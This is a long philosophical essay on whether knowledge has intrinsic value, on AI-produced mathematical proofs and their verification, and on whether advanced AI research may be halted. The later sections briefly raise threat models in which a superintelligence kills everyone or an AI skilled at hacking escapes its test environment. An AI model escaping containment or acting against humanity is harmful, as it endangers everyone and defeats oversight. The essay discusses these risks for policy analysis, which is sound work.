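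In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka argues that knowledge is good because a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, including the capacity to form well-grounded beliefs. He ranks beliefs partly by how much they cover and how many other beliefs they explain. Newton's law of gravitation covers falling apples, the tides and the orbits of the planets, so knowing it is worth more than knowing the height of one tree. On this theory, knowledge improves a person's life even if it brings her no pleasure.

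The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected in 1999 that perfectionists have no neutral way to decide which capacities are central to human nature. For instance, humans are unusually good at lying as well as reasoning. A perfectionist who leaves lying off the list because reasoning is more valuable has assumed what the theory was supposed to explain. Hurka's ranking of beliefs may still be right, but it needs support from judgements like Ross's rather than from facts about human nature.

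### What science brings

On the simpler, instrumental view, science is valuable only because it gives people health, power and pleasure. Vaccination, for example, ended smallpox, which killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since 1978. The view can also explain why astronomy is worth doing even though it doesn't cure disease, since people take pleasure in finding things out.

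The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates instrumental value with a woman who has pneumonia. Her chance of survival is 90% with penicillin and 30% without it. Her brother wants her to have the drug, but if he came to believe it caused pneumonia, he would want just as much to keep it from her.

The same numbers can be used to show when knowledge has instrumental value. Suppose a test could identify the 10% of patients who will die if they take penicillin, and that these patients would have the usual 30% chance of surviving without it. Doctors could then treat only the others, which would raise the woman's overall chance of surviving from 90% to 93%. If those patients would die either way, the test would not improve her chances, because it would not change what anybody did. Her brother might still want to know the result. An instrumentalist has to say either that he wants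 it for some further reason, such as peace of mind, or that he is mistaken to want it.

If knowledge is not valuable in itself, believing that it is would be an understandable mistake. Animals that explored their surroundings found food and noticed predators, so evolution may have made curiosity feel like an end in itself because it was useful. The essay warns against treating a means as if it mattered apart from its end. People rarely make this error in everyday life, where nobody opens car doors all day for fear of getting stuck outside the car, but they do make it in philosophy, and the belief that knowledge is intrinsically valuable might be an example.

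However, love for one's children also helped human genes to survive, and parents don't conclude that their children matter only as carriers of genes. The origin of an attitude doesn't settle whether it is correct. An instrumentalist can reply that we would think knowledge valuable in itself whether or not it was, so our intuitions are weak evidence. This is a better argument, but it applies equally to pleasure, which we would also have evolved to want whether or not it was valuable. Someone who values science for the pleasure it brings therefore can't use the argument against knowledge alone.

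### How many blades of grass?

Trivial truths are a harder problem for people who value knowledge for its own sake. A particular lawn has an exact number of blades of grass, but almost nobody thinks finding it out is worth an afternoon of counting. If every truth were worth knowing regardless of everything else, a person could lead an excellent life by counting the grass on one lawn after another.

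Ross thought that knowledge of general principles was worth more than knowledge of isolated facts, and Hurka can say that the number of blades of grass explains nothing. But even tiny values should add up. If one count were worth a millionth as much as discovering a law of physics, a million counts would be worth as much as the discovery, which is hard to believe. To avoid this, a defender of intrinsic value has to say that isolated facts are worth nothing, or that their value doesn't add up in this simple way.

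Kitcher suggests a different answer in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), where he compares science to making maps. No map shows everything, and what belongs on a map depends on what its users want to know. A hiker and a geologist need different maps of the same valley, though both maps can be accurate. Kitcher thinks the significance of a truth also depends on human interests. A truth is significant because it helps to answer questions that people have, whether for practical purposes or out of curiosity. The number of blades of grass on a lawn would become significant if an ecologist needed it to estimate how many insects the lawn could feed.

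Kitcher doesn't claim that the truth depends on us, since the number of blades of grass would be the same if nobody cared. He also counts curiosity as a source of significance, so he doesn't reduce science to its uses. His view fits well with Korsgaard's distinction. Knowledge can be worth having for its own sake, provided it answers a question people have reason to ask. That would explain why the age of the universe is worth knowing and the number of blades of grass usually isn't.

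One worry is that people often ask poor questions. Celebrity marriages probably interest more people than dark matter does, but that doesn't make them more significant. Kitcher therefore appeals to what people would want to know if they understood one another's needs and what science could offer, which also leads him to accept some limits on inquiry. This standard rules out many poor questions, but if well-informed people would choose to study dark matter because it is important, their choice can't be what makes it important.

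### Knowledge that does harm

Suppose a biologist discovers how to make a deadly virus spread through the air. Almost everyone would agree that she shouldn't publish the method. It is less clear whether her knowledge has some intrinsic value that the danger outweighs, or no value at all. If knowledge is valuable regardless of anything else, hers still has value. But if its value depends on certain conditions, using it for murder might remove that value, just as cruelty removes the value of a torturer's happiness.

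On both views, she should keep the method secret, so they differ mainly on whether she would lose anything worth having if she forgot it. That probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Nuclear fusion powers the hydrogen bomb, and it also explains why the Sun shines. Hardly anybody wishes that astronomers didn't know this, even though governments keep the design of the bomb secret. A weapon's design consists largely of quantities, materials and an order of assembly, which explain little about the world, so by Hurka's ranking it has little intrinsic value.

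This makes some secrecy less harmful than it seems, because a government can often hide the instructions for building a technology and leave the explanation of how it works in textbooks. But the two can't always be separated. A general theory of how intelligence works might be one of the deepest discoveries ever made, and a developer might also learn from it how to build a dangerous AI.

### Honesty and openness

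In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described norms of science that require scientists to share their results, judge claims by the same standards whoever makes them, put the truth ahead of personal gain, and treat every claim with organised scepticism. These norms are useful for finding the truth. Scientists build on one another's work, so a false report can waste years of other people's time.

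Honesty seems to matter for other reasons too. A chemist who invents data to support a hypothesis that later turns out to be true may do science little damage, but she still wrongs the colleagues who trusted her. Giving credit is similar. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of copying an approach that he and a colleague had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having any access to their work. Copying would not make the proof any less correct, but it would give Buckmaster reason to complain.

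In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams argued that a society gets the benefits of honesty only if most people value honesty for its own sake. Suppose a researcher is honest only when it benefits her. She will falsify a result whenever nobody can catch her, and colleagues who know this can't rely on anything she reports.

Openness seems more like an ordinary means to an end. Hospitals keep patients' records private, and few people think this corrupts medicine. Disputes about openness also tend to be about what exposes errors fastest. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, rests on consistent foundations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that the company first gave the 1,147-page manuscript only to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was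 correct before releasing it.

The committee released it about a month later. A blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the secrecy left misleading claims unchallenged. For example, OpenAI had described part of the work as completing the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles, but the critic found no trace of the Higgs field in it, which the Standard Model requires. Both sides treated openness as a matter of getting at the truth, since the committee wanted to avoid spreading a mistake and the critic wanted more people to look for one.

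If curiosity is a virtue, it is probably one only when people direct it at things they may properly investigate. A neighbour who secretly reads your diary is curious, but this doesn't make his behaviour any better.

### Ants and scientists

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks whether ants could have made humans serve their interests, in order to explore whether humans could make a superintelligence serve theirs. He imagines several arrangements through the memoirs of humans who serve ants.

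In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, and find this satisfying. They never develop science. When a disease wipes out whole colonies, they have no theory of infection and don't know what to do, and they aren't especially troubled. Most readers will think something has gone badly wrong, but the example can't show that knowledge has intrinsic value, because science could also have saved the ants.

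A later memoir separates the two kinds of value better. The humans are allowed to study the world in their spare time but not to do anything new for the ants. They soon identify the fungus that is killing the colonies, but the colonies collapse anyway. If these humans are better off than those in the first memoir, it isn't because their science helped the ants. An instrumentalist can reply that they are better off because they enjoy studying. To rule that out, we would have to suppose that the bridge builders enjoy themselves just as much, which returns us to Ross's comparison of two worlds.

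In the sixth memoir, the humans have filled Mars with laboratories. They protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and volcanic eruptions, and they are working out how to move the Earth to safety as the Sun changes. The ants live as they always have and don't know what a planet is. They get nearly all the practical benefits of science without knowing any of it.

If a superintelligence looked after people in this way, they might be healthy, safe and content while understanding almost nothing about how it was done. Someone who values science only for its results should have no complaint about this, but someone who values understanding would think people had lost something important. That loss may be greater for humans than for ants, because humans, unlike ants, can understand astronomy.

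Conitzer doesn't draw this conclusion. He says he will argue neither for nor against the idea that a superintelligence's freedom has value in itself, and he focuses on what the ants would want. He also warns that our sympathy for the human scientists might mislead us, since they stand for machines. But his example raises the question of whether it matters who has knowledge. The universe in the sixth memoir contains an enormous amount of it, and the ants have none. Nothing is missing if all that matters is that somebody has the knowledge, but if each of us has a reason to understand the world ourselves, somebody else's knowledge can't replace our own.

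### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians now face a version of this problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 unsolved problems, written largely by an unreleased AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) quotes the company's aim "to push the frontier of human knowledge". One manuscript claims a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had done this would have instantly won a Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour.

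Whether these manuscripts contain knowledge depends first on whether they are correct. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, described their status four days after the release:

| Status on 10 October 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI claimed to have solved fully | 63% of 372, or about 234 |
| Problems with only special cases solved | 27% of 372, or about 100 |
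| Results with a complete proof in Lean | 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
| Manuscripts repaired | 14 |

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be right or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The three withdrawals came from a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

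Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a certain statement, but not that the statement is the one people were interested in. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about all odd numbers but accidentally types a definition that covers only those below 1,000. Lean would accept a correct proof about those numbers, and the original claim would remain unproved. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

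A mismatch of another kind had already turned up in the Navier–Stokes proof, which is not among the 722 manuscripts. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper don't contain the same proof. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians are trying to learn from a different proof than the one the computer checked.

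Suppose a manuscript is correct and its Lean proof matches the problem, but nobody can follow the argument. We would know that the theorem is true without understanding why, much as a patient can know that a drug works without knowing how.

Knowing whether a mathematical claim is true can be very useful, even if nobody understands the proof. In late October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the hypothesis is false, programmers have a reason to look for faster methods. By contrast, knowing that the Yang–Mills result is true changes little, because physicists already use the theory successfully and assume that its foundations are sound. A proof would be valuable mainly for the understanding it gave people.

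The arguments for intrinsic value also favour understanding over bare facts. Ross's better world is one whose inhabitants understand its laws. Few people would probably prefer a world just because it contained a hard drive full of correct proofs that nobody could follow. Mathematicians reacted similarly in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston later wrote that the controversy reflected people's desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

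Karl Popper thought that knowledge could exist without anyone who understands it. He argued that if a computer printed tables of logarithms that no one ever read, the tables would still contain objective knowledge. This is a reasonable way to use the word "knowledge", since the tables are accurate and anyone could look things up in them. But it doesn't show that unread tables are valuable in themselves, because their value seems to lie in what readers could do with them.

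Some of the difficulty in understanding the work may be temporary. A mathematician quoted in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But a badly written manuscript can contain a simple idea that someone else may be able to explain. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted described the release as the start of a process and said people needed time to understand the work. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops to help.

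In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, and no mathematician can fully absorb it. Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The comparison is helpful, but people wrote the classification, so at least one person presumably understood each part. When an AI writes a proof, there may at first be no one who understands any of it.

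Even a proof that everybody understood might be of little interest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant. Other mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the problems itself, because they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have asked such specific questions. On Kitcher's view, answering a question that nobody has reason to ask is like counting blades of grass. However, mathematicians often discover only later why a question matters, so it is too early to dismiss these results.

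If an AI system can have a mind and understand why a theorem is true, Ross could count its understanding as a good, since he doesn't require the knower to be human. Hurka's theory wouldn't count it as part of a good human life, which he thinks depends on people developing their own capacities. If AI systems have no minds, an unread proof only gives people the chance to acquire knowledge.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected in a letter to the way AI companies treat mathematics. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. Students learn to think partly by spending hours stuck on a problem, and they can lose those hours when a model supplies the answer. In 1778 the German writer Gotthold Lessing took a more extreme view, writing that if God offered him all truth in one hand and the endless search for it in the other, he would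 choose the search.

Few people would apply Lessing's choice to medicine, because it would be monstrous to withhold a cure so that researchers could enjoy looking for it. His choice is more plausible in pure mathematics, where nobody suffers while a theorem is unproved. Even there, the search would lose much of its point if people didn't care about finding the answer.

### Intrinsic value can still lose

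If knowledge has intrinsic value, it is valuable for its own sake, but that doesn't settle how valuable it is. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a brother wants to save his sister's life for its own sake, but he wouldn't give her penicillin if her survival somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would still grieve for her, because her life would have value even though other people's lives outweighed it.

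Knowledge can be valuable in itself and still be outweighed by other things. If a fire threatened both a child and the only copy of an unpublished theory, everyone should save the child, even if nobody would ever rediscover the theory. Knowledge can also matter more than comfort, since a mathematician may sensibly put up with a headache to finish a proof that will never be useful. W. D. Ross, who thought knowledge good in itself, ranked virtue above it. Someone who values understanding as he did can therefore accept that some discoveries should wait, especially if the danger is human extinction, which would also end human inquiry.

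Medicine has already had to decide what the pursuit of knowledge can justify. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men in Alabama, and it continued to withhold penicillin after the drug became the standard treatment. The study would have been just as wrong if doctors had learned a great deal from it. Ethics committees now reject such experiments before they begin, and a doctor can support that decision while wishing she knew what the experiment would have found.

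## May a line of research be forbidden, and what would science lose?

Ethics committees judge an experiment mainly by its effects on participants. But superintelligence could kill people who have never heard of the research. A ban as wide as the draft treaty's would cover lectures and papers as well as experiments. Most scientists would resist such limits, and they have good arguments.

### Why leave inquiry free?

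*Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi, 2012) sets out three reasons Mill gave in *On Liberty* for letting people dispute any opinion. If the accepted opinion is false, critics may expose the error. If it is true, people who have to defend it will understand it better. And since most opinions are only partly true, a rival opinion may supply the missing part.

All three reasons apply to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. If the claim is wrong, AI researchers are among the people most likely to find out, and a law that silenced them could protect the mistake it was based on. This is a strong argument for letting people study existing systems and publish their doubts, but a weaker one for letting them build a superintelligence, because nobody has to build one to argue about what it would do.

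The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended free inquiry as efficient. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces home, few of those pieces will fit together, but if they all work in sight of one another, each can respond as soon as someone else places a piece. If a director told everyone what to do, the group could achieve only what one person could work out alone. Polanyi thought central direction would likewise bring science almost to a standstill.

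He also thought that nobody can tell in advance what a discovery will be good for. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC panel show what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and a few months later the first atomic bomb exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the bomb when Einstein began his work, but by the time of the show many scientists in the Manhattan Project knew they were building one. Dangers often become easier to foresee as research gets closer to an application, so a ban that would have made no sense at the start may be reasonable later.

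Polanyi argues mainly against steering science. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote, and he gave the example of the Soviet Union, which stopped research in genetics for 25 years. His view therefore counts more against a government that tries to direct researchers towards useful medical AI than against one that forbids a certain kind of training run. He also excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument. Companies now build most advanced AI, their managers choose many of the problems, and those that hide their methods have already withdrawn from the open exchange on which his argument depends.

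### Thinking, publishing and building

Mill thought free speech had limits. He would let a newspaper print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but he thought the law could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, places science on a similar continuum between thinking and doing, since running a funded experiment is more than expressing an idea.

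Publishing falls somewhere in between. *Ought Research to be Unrestricted?* (1981) separates the freedom to investigate from the freedom to tell the public what one has found. Scientists can't make progress without talking to one another, but that alone doesn't give them a right to announce their conclusions to everyone. That right needs another basis, such as a general principle of free speech or the public's claim to knowledge it has paid for. If the basis is public funding, people have a stronger claim to what a university learns with a public grant than to what an AI company learns with its investors' money.

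Sinsheimer admits in *An Inquiry Into Inquiry* that it is "akin to heresy" for a scientist to challenge free inquiry. But he points out that full freedom was easy to defend when people knew little and their technology was weak.

AI doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Someone who proves a theorem about learning is only thinking. Someone who publishes a better training method is expressing an idea, but the method may be a short program that anyone with enough chips can run the same day. Training a large model is both running an experiment and building something, because researchers can find out what the model can do only by making it.

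A ban is easiest to justify for large training runs, because they would create the dangerous system and hardly anyone would consider them speech. Restricting publication needs a better reason, such as keeping inspections effective. None of these arguments supports forbidding people to ask how intelligence works.

### Jonas's duty of caution

The German-born American philosopher Hans Jonas thought modern technology required a new kind of ethics. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) observes that older rules, such as loving one's neighbour, concern people who are alive at the same time. Nobody blamed a well-meaning person for the distant effects of his actions, because people had little power over the distant future. Now that people have that power, Jonas proposes a further rule: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He addresses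 it more to governments than to individuals, and he worries that elected governments will neglect it because people not yet born have no lobby.

Hans Jonas argues that our power to act has outgrown our power to foresee the results, so ignorance of the final consequences is itself a reason for restraint. He later called his method a heuristics of fear. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) explains that when forecasts differ, Jonas wants us to listen to the ones that warn of catastrophe. He thought it unjust to laugh at such warnings if nothing happens, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books).

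This advice is hard to follow when both sides make alarming forecasts. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but so might an engineered virus that a safe superintelligence would have stopped. We can't use fear to choose between these forecasts, so we still have to compare how likely they are.

Jonas also concedes that someone who sacrifices the future for the present isn't contradicting himself. He thinks the duty to keep humanity going must rest on metaphysics, but Bertrand doubts that he established it. This doubt matters less for AI than for slower dangers, since superintelligence might kill people alive now, and older rules already protect them.

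Jonas urges caution, but he also calls knowledge a prime duty and says it should match the scale of what we can do. That counts in favour of safety research, and against any halt so strict that nobody could learn how advanced AI behaves. But he would be less impressed than Bostrom by the prospect of ending ageing. He suspected that a world without death would also have to be without births, and that it would lose the curiosity of people seeing everything for the first time.

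### Kitcher's argument and the trouble with bans

Philip Kitcher thinks Mill's values can count against free inquiry. On his reading, Mill cared most about the freedom to pursue our own good in our own way, and free speech matters because it serves that freedom. Research that destroys some people's chance to live as they choose may therefore lose its protection.

Kitcher has in mind studies of whether women or some racial groups are naturally less able than others. He thinks such research does harm under certain conditions, which Eigi describes. Traces of an old prejudice survive in society. Both researchers and the public overrate evidence for the prejudice and underrate evidence against it. A study that supports the prejudice makes life worse for people who are already disadvantaged, but one that refutes it does little to help them. Kitcher thinks nobody has a right to do the research under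 these conditions. In a passage that Victor quotes, he calls the duty to care for disadvantaged people "far less controversial than any duty to seek the truth".

Kitcher's conclusion seems to apply to superintelligence, which could end everyone's pursuit of their own good, including that of disadvantaged people. The evidence may be similarly biased, because a developer who will make billions from a model is likely to believe too readily that it is safe. But in Kitcher's cases, research hurts people by changing what others believe about them, whereas a dangerous AI could kill people whatever anyone believed.

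Kitcher opposes an official ban even on the research he condemns. He expects a ban to make people think officials are hiding an uncomfortable truth, which would strengthen the prejudice. Victor calls this the banning dilemma. Nobody would need a ban if everyone accepted that people are equal, and those who don't accept it will consider the ban illegitimate. Kitcher would rather scientists restrained themselves, though he admits this is unrealistic while such studies attract so much attention.

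Other philosophers doubt that self-restraint would be better. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin warn that conscientious researchers would leave the field to prejudiced ones. Kitcher replies that sometimes nobody would take over the abandoned work. Victor thinks that informal pressure can look as much like censorship as a law does, and that a law at least protects the people at risk. Eigi would leave the research legal, rely on criticism from a diverse scientific community, and refuse to call a result knowledge if its defenders ignored their critics. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) rejects some of Kitcher's main premises.

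Criticism can often correct a false theory about women, but it can't disable a dangerous machine. The banning dilemma is also less serious for AI. Nearly everyone agrees that drunk driving is dangerous, but we still need a law against it because a few people do it anyway. A ban on AI research could still backfire in other ways. Research might move to less scrupulous countries, as Bostrom warns, and some people would suspect the government of wanting the technology for itself. *If Anyone Builds It* treats public ignorance of the danger as a large part of the problem. If that is right, a ban imposed before most people were persuaded might not last long.

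### Four precedents

Scientists and governments have restricted dangerous research before. These four cases differ in almost every respect:

| Case | What stopped | Who decided | How long | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some gene-splicing experiments, chiefly with toxins, antibiotic resistance and tumour viruses | Leading biologists, who then agreed safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California | About seven months | A short delay for most work, and a longer one for some cancer research |
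| US nuclear secrecy and the *Progressive* case, 1979 | Publication of facts about weapons design | Congress, then a federal judge | The secrecy law dates from 1946 and still applies; the order against the magazine lasted about six months | Less open physics, and a magazine unable to publish |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | New federal money for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The US government | Three years | 21 interrupted projects, of which 10 later received exemptions |
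| Mirror life, since December 2024 | Nothing yet, since nobody can make it | 38 scientists, who called on others not to create it | Until there is strong evidence that it would be safe | Possible ways of making long-lasting drugs |

The biologists of 1974 could resume quickly because they found ways to contain the danger. They bred weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and experiments in the following years suggested that most of the work was safer than they had feared. The US government then relaxed the rules. Some people thought scientists had too much control over the decision. In a 1977 talk printed alongside *Who Decides Who Decides?*, Daniel Callahan, director of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argued that the public should have a central role and that scientists should be open about what they didn't know.

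In the *Progressive* case, the journalist Howard Morland worked out the main idea of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. Readers still could not build a bomb, because they had no plutonium or enriched uranium. Controlling these materials probably did more than secrecy to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

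The gain-of-function pause covered only federal funding, so privately funded laboratories could legally continue. It ended with a new system for reviewing risky projects, but the dispute continued, and President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

Mirror life would consist of bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and natural predators might be unable to digest it. It could then spread without limit. Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had hoped to create mirror cells. They would still allow chemists to make individual mirror-image molecules.

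Mirror life is the closest of these precedents to superintelligence, because it could threaten everyone, doesn't exist yet and might be impossible to recall. But the scientists thought it was at least ten years away, and no large industry depended on it. AI companies have investors and paying customers, so they could ignore a pause in government grants. AI is also harder to contain than a weakened bacterium, since a system good at hacking may break out of its test environment. Biologists could learn from small experiments how dangerous gene splicing was, whereas small AI models may reveal little about what a superintelligence would do.

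Chips might be to advanced AI what uranium was to the bomb. But the comparison weakens as algorithms improve, because the same chips can then train more capable models, while a bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium.

### What would a halt cost science?

How much science would lose from a halt depends on how much advanced AI would speed up discovery. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects superintelligence to remove many current obstacles but run into new ones, because scientists must observe a great deal of the world and some observations take a long time.

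Suppose that mathematics, computing and other theoretical work make up a fifth of science, and that general AI would triple the pace there. Suppose too that AI would speed up the other four-fifths by 25%, and that narrow tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, would provide half of that gain. Science as a whole would then advance 1.6 times as fast as it does now, so twenty years would bring 32 years' worth of discoveries.

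Science would lose 12 of those 32 years under a twenty-year halt to all new AI, or 10 if governments exempted narrow tools. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an exemption might save only a small share of the lost discoveries. It could still save a much larger share of the lost lives, because narrow tools are probably most useful in biology and medicine.

Yudkowsky and Soares support such an exemption. *If Anyone Builds It* favours allowing medical AI if it has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". They would also let people keep present chatbots and self-driving cars. They don't oppose technology in general, and they think the United States regulates medicines, housing and nuclear power too strictly. They suggest that people who fear a halt would slow the world down too much could speed up other things, such as experiments to make people healthier. In the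 example above, the rest of science would have to speed up by almost half to make up for the missing general AI, which is a lot to expect from better regulation.

The exemption would be simple to apply to some tools. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. It can't make plans or write software. Its training took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, so the draft treaty would allow anyone to train something similar without asking. But ESM3, a later protein model, took just over 10²⁴, above the treaty's limit. A ceiling on compute alone would therefore forbid some narrow systems, and governments would need to judge others by what they can do.

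Other medical systems would be much harder to classify. An AI that helps design new treatments might have to read thousands of papers, form hypotheses, write code and plan experiments, which are also the skills it would need to do AI research. It would be a medical system only because its owner used it for medicine, and the owner could later use it for something else. Companies would also have a strong incentive to describe general models as medical ones. An inspector who saw only how much power a data centre used couldn't tell whether its models were being used for medicine.

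The exemption will probably work for systems with limited inputs and outputs that inspectors can test, but it is unlikely to work for an "AI scientist", the system that many people hoping for rapid cures want most.

### Speeding up safety

Nielsen, a physicist who wrote a textbook on neural networks, considered giving up his work on technology and taking the book offline, but decided that such gestures were short-sighted. He rejects both racing ahead without much concern for safety and treating a stop as the only hope. His alternative is "coceleration", which means speeding up safety and capabilities together.

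His main worry is what he calls a recipe for ruin, a simple and cheap procedure that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover such recipes if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up. Making AI obedient wouldn't solve the problem, because a doomsday cult could give orders to an obedient superintelligence.

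Nielsen builds on Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He adds that a society should preserve liberal values while doing so. He doesn't expect companies to provide all the protection, though they do it well when customers can see the danger. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build safer planes.

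Companies are worse at preventing harm that is slow or falls on everyone. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. These made kitchens safer but damaged the ozone layer. Decades passed before anyone understood the problem, and dealing with it took an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol. It helped that Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had already been looking for substitutes and could profit from the change. An AI company likewise has a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, but much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that its rivals might cause. Nielsen wants better institutions to provide that kind of safety.

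This approach is attractive, but it is unclear how to follow it because researchers often can't tell which discoveries will be protective. Nielsen mentions a mousepox experiment in which scientists accidentally made the virus far more lethal, and he quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that it is never possible "to separate the lions from the lambs". He also accepts that some recipes for ruin may have no defence. The only protection might then be to suppress the branch of science that leads to them, so his approach may still require a ban. The approach is most helpful for deciding which research to support during a pause.

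### When would a pause preserve more science?

People who value knowledge for its own sake can weigh the discoveries that a halt would delay against those that extinction would prevent. Suppose governments stopped all discovery for twenty years, and this cut the chance that a catastrophe would end science from 10% to 5%. Suppose also that the catastrophe would come at the end of those twenty years, that discovery otherwise continues at a constant rate, and that science would last another T years if it survived.

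If science would otherwise last T years beyond the danger, people can expect 20 + 0.90T years of discovery without the stop and 0.95T years with it. The stop therefore preserves more science only if 0.05T is greater than 20, which requires T to be over 400 years. Modern science is roughly 400 years old, so this is plausible but not certain.

The assumption that discovery proceeds at a constant rate matters a lot. If discoveries later became harder to make and the rate fell by half, science would have to last over 800 years for the stop to be worthwhile. If discovery instead sped up by 1% a year forever, the stop would never be worthwhile, because science would always be twenty years behind where it could have been. It would therefore be about 18% slower at any given date, while its chance of surviving would be only about 5.6% higher in relative terms (0.95 divided by 0.90). If there is only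 so much to discover, a delay might not reduce what science eventually learns.

No serious proposal would stop all discovery. If a halt covered only general AI, ordinary science would continue at today's pace, and the faster science would start when the halt ended. The pause then pays off sooner:

| Pace of science with general AI | How long science must last after a 20-year pause |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times today's | 36 years |
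| 1.6 times today's | 150 years |
| 2 times today's | 200 years |
| 10 times today's | 360 years |

Even if general AI would make science ten times faster, the figure stays below 400 years, because the pause also makes it more likely that people will get centuries of that faster science. This gives someone who values knowledge for its own sake a good reason to support a pause. A twenty-year delay doesn't make a theorem less valuable, whereas people who need a cure may die before it arrives.

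Under a permanent ban, by contrast, the faster science never starts. If general AI would double the pace of science, allowing it gives a 90% chance of science at double speed, and banning it gives a 95% chance of science at the present speed. The ban therefore yields less knowledge on average, however long science lasts. At these levels of risk, this holds whenever general AI would speed up science by more than about 5.6%.

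The result changes if the danger is much greater. Suppose that building superintelligence has a 95% chance of ending science, as Yudkowsky might expect, and that a permanent ban would cut this to 5%. AI would then have to make science more than 19 times faster for the ban to lose more knowledge than it saved. The speed-up also matters less if the goal is for people to understand the discoveries, since AI might produce results much faster than anyone could learn them.

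A later government may also lift a ban after decades or centuries. If general AI would double the pace of science, then on the assumptions used for the table, each extra year of waiting adds ten years to the time science must continue afterwards to make up for the delay. A century-long halt would therefore require a thousand years of science. Someone who supports a halt for the sake of knowledge should want regular reviews at which its defenders have to show that the danger remains.

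## May a society be led to value science and progress less?

A halt that lasts for generations will survive its many reviews only if people still want it, and it will work only if they obey it. If the most talented students still think building a superintelligence is the greatest thing anyone could do, some of them will look for ways around the law, and their friends will keep quiet about it. Some supporters of a ban therefore think ideological change is needed too. One of them argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that a ban should come with less individualistic and less present-oriented values, because people who hope for new cures in their own lifetimes will otherwise find the wait hard to accept.

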